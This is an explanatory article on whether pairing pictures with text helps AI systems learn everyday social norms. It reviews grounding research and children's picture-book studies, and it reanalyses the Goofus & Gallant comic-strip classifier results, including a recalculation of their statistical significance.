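# Do pictures of good and bad conduct teach AI systems social norms better than text alone?

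## What the question asks

Teaching social norms to an AI system means training it to tell acceptable from unacceptable conduct, or to behave acceptably itself. Most of the material researchers have built for this consists of short written accounts of what somebody did, each with a verdict. A smaller body of work adds pictures. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) collected drawings and captions from a children's comic strip about manners and argued that they are ideal for training socially normative agents. Whether the drawings teach anything that words would not is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "text alone" and "better" mean.

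### Norms, and scenes that keep or break them

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about how one should behave in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) defines it similarly and adds that a norm is not merely a habit or a belief. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever they expected of others, so this habit is not a norm. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a norm provided they expect others to follow it and to approve of following it.

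*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) covers five everyday norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering in a park, keeping one's place in a line, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person. A scene is normative if someone in it keeps such a norm and non-normative if someone breaks one. A contrast pair is two items that differ only in whether the norm is kept.

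The act alone often does not determine whether a scene shows good or bad conduct. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of reading a book, which is fine on a couch but wrong while driving. The judgment can also depend on the cultural group. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) describes a gift in Japan of a plate painted with four fish, which would offend where three fish would not, because the Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death.

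Some norms are hardly visible in a picture. Yerukola and colleagues left out rules such as staying humble or using honorific titles. They also left out a rule about which family gives the tea set at a wedding, because a picture can't show which family gave it. The question therefore concerns only norms that people can be seen keeping or breaking.

### How a vision-language model takes in a picture

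A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text. According to *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), most current models have the same three parts. The vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector, usually a small network, converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the question's words as one sequence and writes an answer.

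The parts can differ greatly in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used a connector of 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to join a vision encoder of about 400 million to a language model of 743 billion. They trained only the connector and froze the other two parts, leaving their parameters unchanged. Most developers instead update the encoder and the language model together, often in steps. *Hierarchical Pre-Training of Vision Encoders with Large Language Model* (2026), for example, first trains the connector, then the connector and the language model, and finally all three parts.

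Fine-tuning is further training of such a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Each example here contains a picture $x$, accompanying words $q$ and the desired answer $a$, a verdict such as "acceptable". The model gives the desired answer some probability $p(a \mid x, q)$, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the average of $-\log p(a \mid x, q)$ over all examples, which makes the desired answers more probable. This is called paired training because it uses pictures together with the text that belongs to them. Text-only training drops $x$ or replaces it with a written description $d$, so the probability becomes $p(a \mid q)$ or $p(a \mid d, q)$.

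A text-only example sends nothing through the vision encoder or the connector, so it can change only the language model, while paired training can change all three parts. Unless experimenters control for this, their two groups of models may differ in which parts changed as well as in what the training material contained. Also, "without pictures" describes only the fine-tuning. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) recounts how the developers of Qwen2.5-VL, Alibaba's family of vision-language models, first trained its encoder to match pictures to captions and then trained the whole model to answer questions about pictures. Such a model can already recognize crutches before anyone fine-tunes it on norms, with or without drawings.

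### What "text alone" can mean

One drawing in the corpus of Al Nahian and colleagues shows a boy putting salad on the plate of another boy, who is on crutches. The drawing comes from a comic strip in which a boy called Gallant behaves well and a boy called Goofus behaves badly, so everything Gallant does is labeled normative and everything Goofus does is labeled non-normative. The paper prints this drawing without its caption, but the helpful act suggests that it is a Gallant panel. If the caption were "He puts salad on the other boy's plate," the possible training conditions would be as follows.

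| Training condition | What the model receives along with the label "normative" |
|---|---|
| Text-only, the act | The caption |
| Text-only, scene description | The caption, and a written account: two boys stand at a salad bar, one has crutches, the other leans against him towards the food, smiles and fills his plate |
| Text-only, larger body of text | The caption, and many thousands of other written cases, some of them about helping injured people |
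| Paired | The caption and the drawing |

The caption doesn't mention the crutches. A model given only the caption is told that putting food on somebody else's plate is good, though in another canteen it would be meddling. A model given the drawing has a chance to connect the good mark with the crutches, and so does a model given the scene description, a written account of everything relevant that the picture shows.

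"Text alone" can mean the act by itself or the act with a description of its setting, and the difference can be large. Han and colleagues asked models whether an act was wrong, okay or impossible in a pictured setting. On the cases where the human judges agreed, GPT-4 matched their verdict 43.2% of the time when it received only the act, and 74.7% when it also received a machine-written description of the picture. Random guessing would give 33.3%. The researchers looked for acts whose verdict depends on the setting, so the 31.5-point gap is wider than it would be for ordinary captions, and GPT-4 was judging without any fine-tuning on norms.

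How much a picture adds also depends on the caption's wording. Had the caption read "He helps his injured friend get lunch", it would have contained nearly everything needed for the verdict, and the drawing would have added little. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern on a general examination with pictures, where they compared their model with a "blind" control, the same model given the questions without the pictures. On accounting questions, the picture raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7% because it held figures that the question did not repeat. On art questions, which the model could largely answer from general knowledge, accuracy was 63.3% without the picture and 56.7% with it.

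The comic-strip corpus has 819 drawings, while Social Chemistry 101, a written collection that Al Nahian and colleagues mention among earlier work, has 292,000 annotated situations. Someone who wants the most capable model for a given effort may reasonably ask whether 819 drawings work better than a few hundred thousand sentences. But a worse result from the drawings would be weak evidence against pictures themselves, because the amount of material differed as well as its kind. A test of pictures has to keep the number and content of the cases the same.

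### What "better" can mean

After training, researchers can test a model in at least four ways. For the salad bar they might look as follows.

- Judging written cases: the model reads that a boy on crutches is getting lunch and a classmate fills his plate, and has to call this acceptable or unacceptable.
- Judging pictured cases: the model receives a new drawing, say of a girl carrying a tray for a boy whose arm is in a cast, and has to give the same kind of verdict.
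- Transfer to new norms: the case, written or pictured, involves a norm that was absent from the training data, such as waiting one's turn at the salad bar.
- Norm-following: nobody asks for a verdict. The system steers a robot with an order to fetch a salad, and the researchers record what it does when a boy on crutches is struggling with his plate in front of it.

The first two are forms of norm judgement, which means saying whether described or pictured conduct is acceptable. In a pictured test, the wording of a question can give away what only the picture was meant to show, a problem called leakage. For example, if the question about the girl with the tray mentions the boy's broken arm, a model could pass without using the picture.

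The same training could succeed on one test and fail on another. A large language model's training text already includes many mentions of helping injured people, so a drawing that illustrates this norm may teach the model nothing new about it and leave its verdicts on written cases unchanged. The drawing might still teach the model to look for crutches and casts before it answers, which would improve its verdicts on pictured cases.

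However, models can sometimes learn to judge pictures better without training on pictures. Gu, Clark and Kembhavi (2022), in *I can't believe there's no images!*, trained models on text for four tasks, including captioning and answering questions about images. They used encoders that place a picture and its description close together in one numerical space. Tested on real images, the models performed close to models that had trained on images. None of the tasks was about norms, but the result shows that a test that uses pictures does not necessarily favour training on pictures.

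Transfer is the hardest of the judgement tests to set up, because the experimenters have to know which norms the training set contains. Yerukola and colleagues took their training and test norms from different sources and used a language model to filter out any that appeared in both. Without these precautions, a gain could come from test norms that were already in the training set.

Following norms is different from judging conduct correctly. Among people, what someone calls right correlates only loosely with what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1934 field study in which the sociologist Richard LaPiere found widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States but tolerant behaviour towards Chinese guests in the same places. The gap may differ in models, and its size has to be measured. A study that measures only a model's verdicts, however good they are, provides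 no evidence about its conduct.

### Why the scene description is the critical comparison

Suppose a model trained on the salad-bar drawing and hundreds of others like it, each with its caption, beats a model trained on the captions alone. The drawings may have helped only by supplying facts the captions left out, such as the crutches, in which case any other source of those facts would have helped too. Or the pictorial form itself may make the lesson easier to learn. Training a third model on the captions plus written descriptions of the scenes separates the two explanations. If it does as well as the model trained with the drawings, the gain came from the information in the drawings rather than their pictorial form.

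Education researchers have argued for decades about whether the medium of instruction affects how well people learn. Richard Clark held that a medium such as film or print only delivers instruction and has no effect on learning by itself. Nathan and Robinson (2001) report that he compared it to a truck that delivers groceries but doesn't change anyone's nutrition. On that view, a written description of a scene should always teach as well as a drawing, provided it conveys the same information.

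There is a serious reason to doubt that a complete written description will always teach as well as a picture. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguished two ways in which a text and a diagram can be equivalent. They are informationally equivalent if everything in one can be worked out from the other. They may still differ computationally, because a diagram arranges its contents by place and so displays relations that a reader of the text would have to work out, sometimes with great effort. For example, a viewer of the salad-bar drawing can see at once who is standing between another person and the food, which a reader of the written account would have to reconstruct. So if the drawing taught better than a complete description, that would be real evidence for pictures. The experiment would have to show whether a vision-language model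 gets this benefit from a picture, as a human reader may.

In practice, a complete description is hard to get. The crowd worker who described the salad-bar drawing was told to record actions, facial expressions and gaze, and not to guess at feelings. The worker noted that the boy who serves is smiling and even "wobbling", but left out the expression of the boy on crutches. If he looked annoyed, the help might be an imposition. Al Nahian and colleagues had another worker check each description and fill in what was missing, but any such check will miss some gaps. If the drawing then teaches the norm better than the text, the cause could be a detail that nobody wrote down.

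A description can also contain too much. Yerukola and colleagues tested twelve models on pairs of pictures, and the models got both pictures in a pair right in 18.5% of cases on average. The figure was 27.5% when a description was added and 32.4% when the description replaced the picture. However, the descriptions were the prompts that the researchers had used to generate or find the pictures, and a prompt about chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice, for example, singles out the one detail that determines the right answer. A model given the picture has to find that detail among everything else on the table. Yerukola and colleagues treat the figures as generous upper bounds, and the test measured how existing models judge, without comparing models trained differently.

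Human readers can check whether a picture conveys the same thing as a text. Chowdhury and colleagues had a model turn written stories into four-panel comic strips. On the knocking norm, an outside reader's answers to questions about the stories matched the researchers' every time, compared with 95.83% of the time for the comic strips. The comic strips therefore lost a little of the stories' content, though the estimate is rough because each of the two norms had only one reader.

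Now that machines can write descriptions of drawings cheaply, a developer has a practical reason to know whether the descriptions alone would be enough. Han and colleagues were already generating theirs by machine in 2023. Cost is still a fair reason to use an archive of drawings that nobody has described, whether the drawings help through the information they contain or through their visual form. It was a stronger reason when every description needed two paid workers.

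## Theoretical reasons why pictures might or might not help

A picture can help a model through the facts it supplies or through its visual form, and most arguments about pictures concern only one of these. Supporters argue that captions leave out the setting, that words may get part of their meaning from perception, and that material made to teach children should also suit machines. Sceptics answer that many norms depend on things nobody can see, that a vast amount of text already covers norms, and that a picture of an act doesn't show whether the act is right or wrong.

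### Captions leave out the setting

Whether an act is acceptable often depends on the setting, which a picture shows but a short written account usually omits. Reading, for example, is fine on a couch but wrong while driving. Han and colleagues call such norms defeasible, meaning that further facts about the situation can strengthen or cancel them. To find examples, they gave a language model a description of a picture and asked for an act that would be fine in that setting and another setting in which it would be wrong.

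The cost of leaving out the setting is easy to write down. Let $a$ be the act, $s$ the setting and $v$ the verdict. A model that trains on acts alone can at best learn

$$p(v \mid a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a)\, p(v \mid a, s),$$

an average over all the settings in which the act occurs. Suppose 99 of 100 training cases about reading take place on couches or in libraries and one takes place at the wheel. The model then learns that reading is acceptable with probability 0.99, and it gives the driver the same answer. More captions of the same kind won't correct the mistake.

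This shows that the model needs $s$, but $s$ could just as well be a sentence. Han and colleagues' 2023 results give no sign that the pictorial form helped. Vicuna-13B, an open language model, matched the human verdict on 39.9% of the clear cases when given the act alone, and on 42.1% when also given a machine-written description of the picture. Two vision-language models built on Vicuna-13B were given the picture itself and matched the verdict on 34.3% and 39.0%. All four figures are below the 42.5% that comes from always giving the most common verdict, so they mostly show how weak these models were and should not be read as a forecast for current models.

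The argument is stronger for a system that has to judge what a camera shows. Han and colleagues point out that real situations often come without a description of the context. A household robot has to detect the steering wheel or the crutches itself, and training on pictures gives it practice. A developer could instead have one model describe the scene and a second judge the description, as Han and colleagues did in some of their tests. But the first model writes its description without information about which details will affect the verdict, so it may leave them out.

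### Words may need perception behind them

According to theories of grounded cognition, sensory, bodily and emotional experience is part of a word's meaning. If so, a model that has only read about crowding someone lacks part of the concept, and pictures of people standing too close might supply it. Unlike the argument about context, this one implies that pictures could teach something a written description couldn't.

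*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of human concepts models can learn from language. The study used about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two large surveys. In one survey, people rated mostly emotional and general qualities, such as how exciting or concrete a word is. In the other, they rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had trained on text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also trained on images.

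They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons for the emotional and general qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for bodily actions.

None of the 18 qualities was about norms. The closest was valence, or whether a word stands for something good or bad. GPT-3.5's valence ratings correlated with people's at 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So a text-only model had learned this quality very well, though rating single words is much easier than judging a scene.

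Xu and colleagues also found that the image-trained GPT-4 had a larger advantage over GPT-3.5 for qualities more closely tied to vision in human ratings. The strength of that tie accounted for about 70% of the variation in the advantage, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. Valence is among the six qualities least tied to vision, so this pattern suggests that pictures would help little with it. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of training on images because the companies disclose too little about it.

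Other researchers doubt that the missing perception matters this much. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites the study but argues that weak sensory representations don't rule out better ones, since models trained on different kinds of data represent things more similarly as they grow. Qiu (2025) reports that structured, human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone. Xu and colleagues cite similar evidence in humans, from studies in which people with little or no sight from birth respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do.

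A model trained with pictures can do worse than its text-only counterpart. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) compared text-only models with vision-language models built on them. In a test of sensory knowledge, the text-only model BERT scored 72.21% and VisualBERT, the version with pictures, scored 64.18%. BERT scored higher even on the visual items, 70.44% to 65.52%. This is only one pair of models, and both are small and old by current standards.

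In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 recent models to name properties or situations related to abstract words, including moral ones such as "justice". They sorted the answers into types, such as feelings, social situations and word associations. The models' mix of answer types correlated with people's at 0.37 at best, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did.

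When Chlapanis and colleagues instead had the models rate words on 14 named dimensions, including morality, the best correlation rose to 0.76. The paper gives the human ceiling for this task as 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the remaining gap is either moderate or very small. The models therefore encode much of the relevant knowledge and use it when a question names the dimension, but they use it differently from people when the question doesn't.

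Two of the model families in that study allow a rough test of whether pictures help. On the group of dimensions that includes morality, the language model Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.72, and the vision-language model Qwen 3-VL of the same size scored 0.69. At 4 billion parameters, the two were level. Chlapanis and colleagues didn't present these as matched pairs, and they may not be. On the sensory dimensions, the larger Qwen 3-VL scored far lower than the text-only Qwen 3 of the same size, 0.30 against 0.81, which suggests that the models differ in more than their exposure to pictures.

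Even if the theory is right, it supports using pictures before fine-tuning. A vision-language model has already learned about people, food and crutches from images, so a few hundred drawings can add little to that knowledge. To help, they would have to teach it something more specific, such as what crowding looks like and that people mind it.

### Material made to teach children

The comic strip *Goofus & Gallant* has run in the children's magazine *Highlights* since 1946 to teach young readers how to behave. Al Nahian and colleagues, who use the strip, expect its clear lessons to make up in part for the small amount of data it provides. Large collections from online forums or crowd workers, by contrast, may carry the biases of those who wrote them.

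The use of illustrated stories to teach children is a reason to expect pictures to help a model only if children learn conduct from these stories, the illustrations contribute to the learning, and a model would benefit in the same way. Experiments with children only weakly support even the first of these premises.

*Do storybooks with anthropomorphized animal characters promote prosocial behaviors in young children?* (Larsen, Lee and Ganea, 2017) compared how three books affected preschoolers' sharing. One group heard a picture book about a raccoon who learns to share, another heard the same book with human characters drawn in place of the animals, and a third heard a book about seeds. The sample was 96 children aged four to six (Blad, 2017, *Reading & Literacy Report Roundup*). Before and after the reading, the children could give some of their stickers to another child. They gave more than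 before after the human story, and fewer after the raccoon story or the seed book.

*The Animals in Moral Tales*, by Russell and Cain, reports a similar experiment with 179 children aged three to seven at six rural English schools. It used the raccoon and human pictures again, but half the children heard a story about being busy instead of one about sharing. All four groups gave more stickers afterwards, and the human sharing story did no better than the others. The advantage Larsen and her co-authors found may therefore depend on the particular children or procedure, or may have been due to chance.

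A longer programme gave a more encouraging result. In *The effectiveness of social-themed picture book reading in promoting children's prosocial behavior* (Chen, Lyu and Zhu, 2025), the parents of 60 Chinese children aged four and five read them two picture books a week for eight weeks. Half the families received books about sharing, helping, cooperation and friendship, and the rest received books about science, creativity and daily habits. A combined score for helping and sharing rose from 2.00 to 2.70 in the first group and from 2.47 to 2.60 in the second. The first group's gain was significantly larger ($p = 0.036$). But the groups finished almost level, so the first group's lower start may explain part of its larger gain.

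These results concern stories with pictures, and none of the three experiments included the same story without them. Chen and colleagues even matched their two sets of books for the ratio of illustrations to text. *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* (Strouse, Nyhout and Ganea, 2018), a review of research on picture books, found no studies on whether realistic pictures teach moral lessons better than cartoonish ones. It concluded that conversation during reading helps children more than choosing a good book does. The second premise, that the illustrations contribute, is therefore untested in this literature.

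It is also doubtful that findings about children apply to AI systems. Picture books have pictures partly because young children can't read yet, a limitation language models don't share. The sticker experiments also differ from fine-tuning on labelled examples, because they measured whether a story made children more generous minutes later, and many of the children presumably already knew that sharing is good.

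Bad examples may also work differently from good ones. Russell and Cain cite earlier research in which stories about honest characters who did well made children more truthful, while stories about liars who came to a bad end worked no better than neutral ones. This probably doesn't hold for machines, because a model in training learns as much from a case labelled "unacceptable" as from one labelled "acceptable". If it did hold, the Goofus half of the strip would be nearly useless.

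A model that learns norms from comic-strip drawings might struggle to apply them to camera images, since young children can have a similar difficulty moving from drawings to real objects. Strouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which toddlers saw a picture book about assembling a rattle and then received the real parts. Even 18-month-olds could assemble it after seeing colour photographs, but only 30-month-olds could after seeing pencil drawings.

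The argument for using children's materials holds up best where it points out that editors chose clear cases of everyday conduct and paired good examples with bad ones. These choices benefit the captions as much as the drawings, so a good result from the whole corpus would not show that the drawings had contributed.

### Facts that no picture shows

A large share of everyday judgments about conduct depend on consent, ownership, promises and intentions, which a photograph may not show. For example, a photograph of someone taking a bicycle from a rack can look the same whether the person is stealing it or borrowing it. Whether it is theft depends on who owns the bicycle, whether the owner agreed to lend it and whether the rider means to bring it back.

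People who build picture-based tests leave out norms that are hard to depict, as Yerukola and colleagues did with humility and honorific titles. This is sensible, but the remaining norms are the ones pictures are most likely to help with, so a gain on such a test doesn't show that pictures help with norms in general.

In paired training, the caption can supply a fact that the picture doesn't show, such as "He takes his sister's bicycle without asking." A sequence of drawings can also show an earlier promise or request. The objection that pictures leave out such facts therefore applies most strongly to single pictures without captions. A drawing may be unnecessary when its caption states the hidden fact, but it needn't do harm. It could do harm if the caption leaves the fact out, because the model might learn to guess ownership or intention from a person's clothes or expression.

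### Norms are already written down

Drawings of everyday norms are unlikely to teach a model a new rule, because people already write constantly about what others should have done and what happened to those who didn't do it. Some collections of such text are ready to use for training. Al Nahian and colleagues mention Moral Stories, which has 12,000 seven-sentence stories that include a situation, an action and its consequence, and SCRUPLES, which has 32,000 real-life anecdotes and readers' judgments of them. The general text used to train a language model is larger still. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's amounted to 20,000 years of human reading.

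However, even a large amount of text can leave things out, because people rarely write down what everyone can see or do without thinking. Xu and colleagues offer this as one reason why models are so poor at rating bodily actions, and it may also apply to norms about how close to stand or how long to look at a stranger. Pictures of ordinary life would show such conduct even if nobody thought it worth mentioning.

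Some evidence also suggests that text-trained models had gaps in 2023. Han and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to select acts that should be wrong in a given setting, and people judged more than 70% of the resulting cases acceptable or impossible. The researchers blame the language model, but they had also replaced each written setting with a similar picture from an existing collection, so poor matches may account for some of the errors. Later models have improved a great deal, and the remaining gaps could be much smaller.

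### The verdict comes from words

A picture shows what happened but not that it was wrong, which paired training adds as a label. In Russell and Cain's books, for example, the same drawing of a girl picking flowers accompanied "She didn't share!" in one version and "She didn't stop!" in the other. The first sentence makes the drawing part of a story about selfishness, and the second makes it part of a story about being busy.

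In *Tales of Morality*, Rezapour, Jeoung and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they compared stories that people and language models wrote from the same images. People drew on a balanced range of moral values, while the models leaned heavily on care for others. The images evidently left room for different morals, though they had enough moral content for human annotators to label beforehand.

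The argument proves less than it seems to, because a plain caption such as "He puts salad on the other boy's plate" contains no verdict either. The model needs the label in both cases. Text has an advantage only when it includes evaluative words, such as "selfish" or "rudely", or states the rule. A drawing can come close to this by showing how others react. For example, a frown on the face of the person next in line is good evidence that someone has pushed in.

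Since the label comes from outside the picture, a model may connect it with the wrong feature. In the comic strip, the label depends only on which boy is acting. Al Nahian and colleagues replaced the boys' names in the captions with pronouns, but the drawings still show the boys. A model that can tell them apart could get the labels right without learning anything about conduct.

### What each argument predicts

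Each argument implies a pattern of results, and some results would count against it. "Gain" in the table means the improvement from adding drawings to captions during training.

| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Captions leave out the setting | A gain on acts whose verdict changes with the setting, which disappears once the captions come with full scene descriptions | An equally large gain on acts that are fine or wrong almost everywhere |
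| Words need perception | A gain that persists against scene descriptions and extends to written cases | A gain on pictured cases only |
| Children's materials suit machines | Better results from the strip than from the same number of crowd-written or forum cases | Equal results from ordinary cases |
| Many deciding facts are invisible | A gain on norms such as queueing, and none on consent, ownership or promises | A similar gain on both kinds of norm |
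| Text already covers norms | A gain that shrinks as language models improve, and is near zero on written cases | A stable gain in the strongest models |
| The verdict comes from words | Little learning from pictures without labels, and an advantage for captions that evaluate | Better verdicts after training on unlabelled pictures |

Several of these predictions can be true at once. A gain on pictured queues that disappears when the captions come with scene descriptions would fit both the point about settings and the point about invisible facts. A gain on written cases that remained in the comparison with scene descriptions would be the most informative result for the grounding argument, because better recognition of crutches or steering wheels couldn't explain it.

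It is harder to predict whether pictures would help a model follow norms, because most of the arguments concern what a model can recognize or judge. Chlapanis and colleagues' results suggest that models may not use information unprompted even when they can report it if asked. The studies of children measured conduct, but they tested stories and pictures together, with mixed results, and give little reason to expect that pictures would change how a model acts.

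## The direct comparison: the Goofus and Gallant comic strips

Al Nahian and colleagues compared pictures and text directly in an experiment published with their corpus in January 2025. They trained some classifiers on the comic strip's drawings, others on its captions and one on both, and checked how often each matched the strip's portrayal of conduct as good or bad. The classifier trained on both did best, at 76.8%, compared with 72.9% for the best text classifier, a difference of six test items.

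### A comic strip that supplies its own labels

Each strip has two panels about the same kind of situation, one showing Goofus and the other Gallant. According to Mental Floss' *7 Engaging Facts About Goofus and Gallant*, the child psychologist Garry Cleveland Myers created the strip and at first presented the two as elves. One theory is that he wanted to depict bad behaviour rather than bad children.

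Each panel's training label depends on which child it shows, so nobody has to judge the panels one by one. This saves work and keeps the labels consistent, but it gives a single label to panels that contain both good and bad conduct. The researchers mention a boy who tells his father that he thinks he broke the camera and is sorry. He was wrong to break it but right to admit it, and their classifiers struggled with such cases.

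The group first used the strip for text-only training in *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019). In the published version, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2020) say they used only the words of strips from 1995 to 2017, because older strips might teach outdated norms. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a model could not simply learn that "Gallant" means good. This left 1,387 sentences, half for training and half for testing.

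The language model BERT agreed with the strip's labels on 61.4% of the test sentences before fine-tuning and on 90.8% afterwards. Twenty people who judged sentences from the strip agreed with its labels 81.8% of the time. The fine-tuned model was therefore better than people at matching the magazine's labels, which is slightly different from judging conduct. It may have learned the magazine's stricter standards, or wording that its writers used for one boy and not the other.

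Al Nahian and colleagues also tried the models on plot ideas from a 1928 handbook for writers and on summaries of science fiction films and series. They describe the models' performance on these stories as adequate without further training, and nearly as good as on the strip after a little more training. This is some evidence that the models learned more than the strip's style from its captions.

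The 2025 corpus has the same number of texts, 1,387, again with pronouns in place of names, and adds 819 drawings with their captions. Agreement among its annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Adults evidently find some of the strip's lessons less clear than its two-panel format suggests.

### How the classifiers work

Each classifier takes a panel and gives a probability that the panel is normative. The classifiers don't write text, so they aren't vision-language models.

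The picture classifier uses a Vision Transformer as its vision encoder. This network represents each patch of the drawing as a list of numbers and adds one extra list that belongs to no patch. The lists exchange information as they pass through the network's layers, and the extra one comes to summarise the whole drawing. A small projection layer reshapes this summary, and a final classification layer converts it into two probabilities that add up to one. The classifier labels the panel normative if the normative probability is larger.

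The text classifier works the same way, with BERT in place of the Vision Transformer and pieces of words in place of patches. The researchers built two versions of each classifier. In the custom version, they added their own projection and classification layers, which had to learn everything from the comic strips. In the ready-made version, they fine-tuned a standard classifier without adding layers. The ready-made versions did slightly better, and the researchers suggest this is because their final layers had already trained on a lot of other data.

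The combined classifier, which they call a dual encoder, joins the two custom versions. The Vision Transformer summarises the drawing, BERT summarises the caption, and a projection layer maps both summaries into one numerical space. A single classification layer then outputs the label. Because the drawing and caption are summarised before they are combined, the classifier has little ability to match a particular word to a particular part of the drawing. Most current vision-language models can do this more easily because they process image patches and words as one sequence, so a weak result here would not rule out a stronger one with those models.

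The custom text classifier is the fairest text-only comparison because the dual encoder contains it. The ready-made version is the stronger baseline.

### What the percentages amount to

The researchers state that they tested on 164 items, but their percentages fit 155 items instead. With 164 items, 125 correct answers would give 76.22% and 126 would give 76.83%, so the published accuracy of 76.77% would be impossible. With 155 items, 119 correct answers give 76.77%, and the other four accuracies also fit. If the researchers counted normative as the positive class, as they did in their earlier paper, the published shares of normative panels that each classifier recognised show that 91 of the 155 items were normative and 64 were not.

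An earlier study of the same strip, *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2022), used 772 panels, 617 for training and 155 for testing. Because the number 155 appears in both studies, the 2025 experiment probably reused that split, in which case it also trained on 617 panels.

The counts in the following table are a recalculation from the published percentages and do not appear in the paper.

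| Input | Version | Accuracy | Correct, of 155 | Normative panels recognised, of 91 | Non-normative panels wrongly accepted, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | Custom | 70.3% | 109 | 62 | 17 |
| Drawing | Ready-made | 72.3% | 112 | 73 | 25 |
| Caption | Custom | 71.0% | 110 | 67 | 21 |
| Caption | Ready-made | 72.9% | 113 | 71 | 22 |
| Both | Dual encoder | 76.8% | 119 | 71 | 16 |

A classifier that called every panel normative would get 91 right, or 58.7%. All five did clearly better, and the drawings alone were about as informative as the captions alone.

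The dual encoder and the best text classifier each identified 71 of the 91 normative panels correctly. The dual encoder got six more panels right overall because it mislabelled 16 non-normative panels as normative, compared with the text classifier's 22. It got nine more panels right than the custom text classifier, recognising four more normative panels and mislabelling five fewer non-normative ones.

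### Whether the gain could be chance

The researchers write that combining drawings and captions "significantly improves" the predictions, but they report no statistical test. The appropriate one is McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the same items. Panels that both get right or both get wrong don't help to tell the classifiers apart, so the test ignores them. Let $b$ be the number of panels that only the dual encoder gets right and $c$ the number that only the text classifier gets right. If the two were equally good, each of these $b + c$ disagreements would be like a coin toss. The exact probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is then, for $b > c$,

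$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

The researchers do not report $b$ and $c$, but their published figures give the difference, $b - c$, which is six against the best text classifier and nine against the custom one. The next table, also a recalculation, gives $p$ for each possible number of new errors, meaning panels that the text classifier got right and the dual encoder got wrong.

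| New errors ($c$) | $p$ for a gain of six | $p$ for a gain of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.109 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.146 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.180 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.064 |

The gain over the best text classifier is significant at $p < 0.05$ only if the dual encoder made no errors that the text classifier avoided. Each classifier missed 20 normative panels, and these would have to be the same 20. The 16 non-normative panels that the dual encoder accepted would also all have to be among the 22 that the text classifier accepted. The errors of two separately trained networks are very unlikely to overlap this much.

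The gain over the custom text classifier has a better chance, since it allows up to four new errors. But the text classifier would still have to share at least 32 of the dual encoder's 36 errors. If the two classifiers' errors were unrelated, about 25 of the 36 would be new. The real number is probably lower, because both classifiers contain BERT and some panels are hard for any classifier, but four or fewer would require a remarkably large overlap.

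The two text classifiers used the same captions and still differed by three correct answers, half the gain in question. The researchers also report only one result per classifier, so readers cannot tell how much the figures would change if the training were repeated from another random starting point.

The drawings may still have helped, because a real improvement of four percentage points could easily fail to reach significance on 155 panels. A decisive test would need far more panels. The researchers could publish $b$ and $c$ to settle the narrower question of whether the difference on their own test set is statistically significant.

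### Other explanations for the gain

Even if the gain is real, it might not come from what the drawings show about conduct. The most obvious alternative is that the classifier recognises the boys, who remain visible in the drawings.

It is unclear how easy Goofus and Gallant are to tell apart. Judy Burke, an editor of the magazine, told Mental Floss that the boys "look slightly different from each other" and have different parents in the panels. Troy Media's *Nearly 80 years after its creation, Goofus and Gallant still spark debate* quotes the journalist Julie Beck, who considers them "essentially identical". A classifier could use a difference that a casual reader overlooks, such as a hairstyle or a typical expression, but several artists drew the strip between 1995 and 2017, which would make any single feature less reliable.

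The pattern of errors does not show whether the dual encoder learned to recognise misbehaviour or simply to recognise Goofus. Either could explain why the drawings improved on the best text classifier only for Goofus's panels. The researchers could have separated these explanations by covering the boys' faces and clothes, or by testing on drawings of other children.

The psychology study *Is He Being Bad?* (Carter, Williams and colleagues, 2012) used the same strip with 12 children with autism and 13 without. The children looked at pairs of panels and indicated in which one the blond-haired boy was being bad. Carter and colleagues balanced how often the correct answer was on the left or right and matched the number of visible faces within each pair. The 2025 paper reports no such controls. The printed strip shows Goofus on the left and Gallant on the right, so any traces of a panel's position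 that survived the cropping could reveal its label. The number of people in a panel could also reveal the label if Gallant tends to appear with more people than Goofus does.

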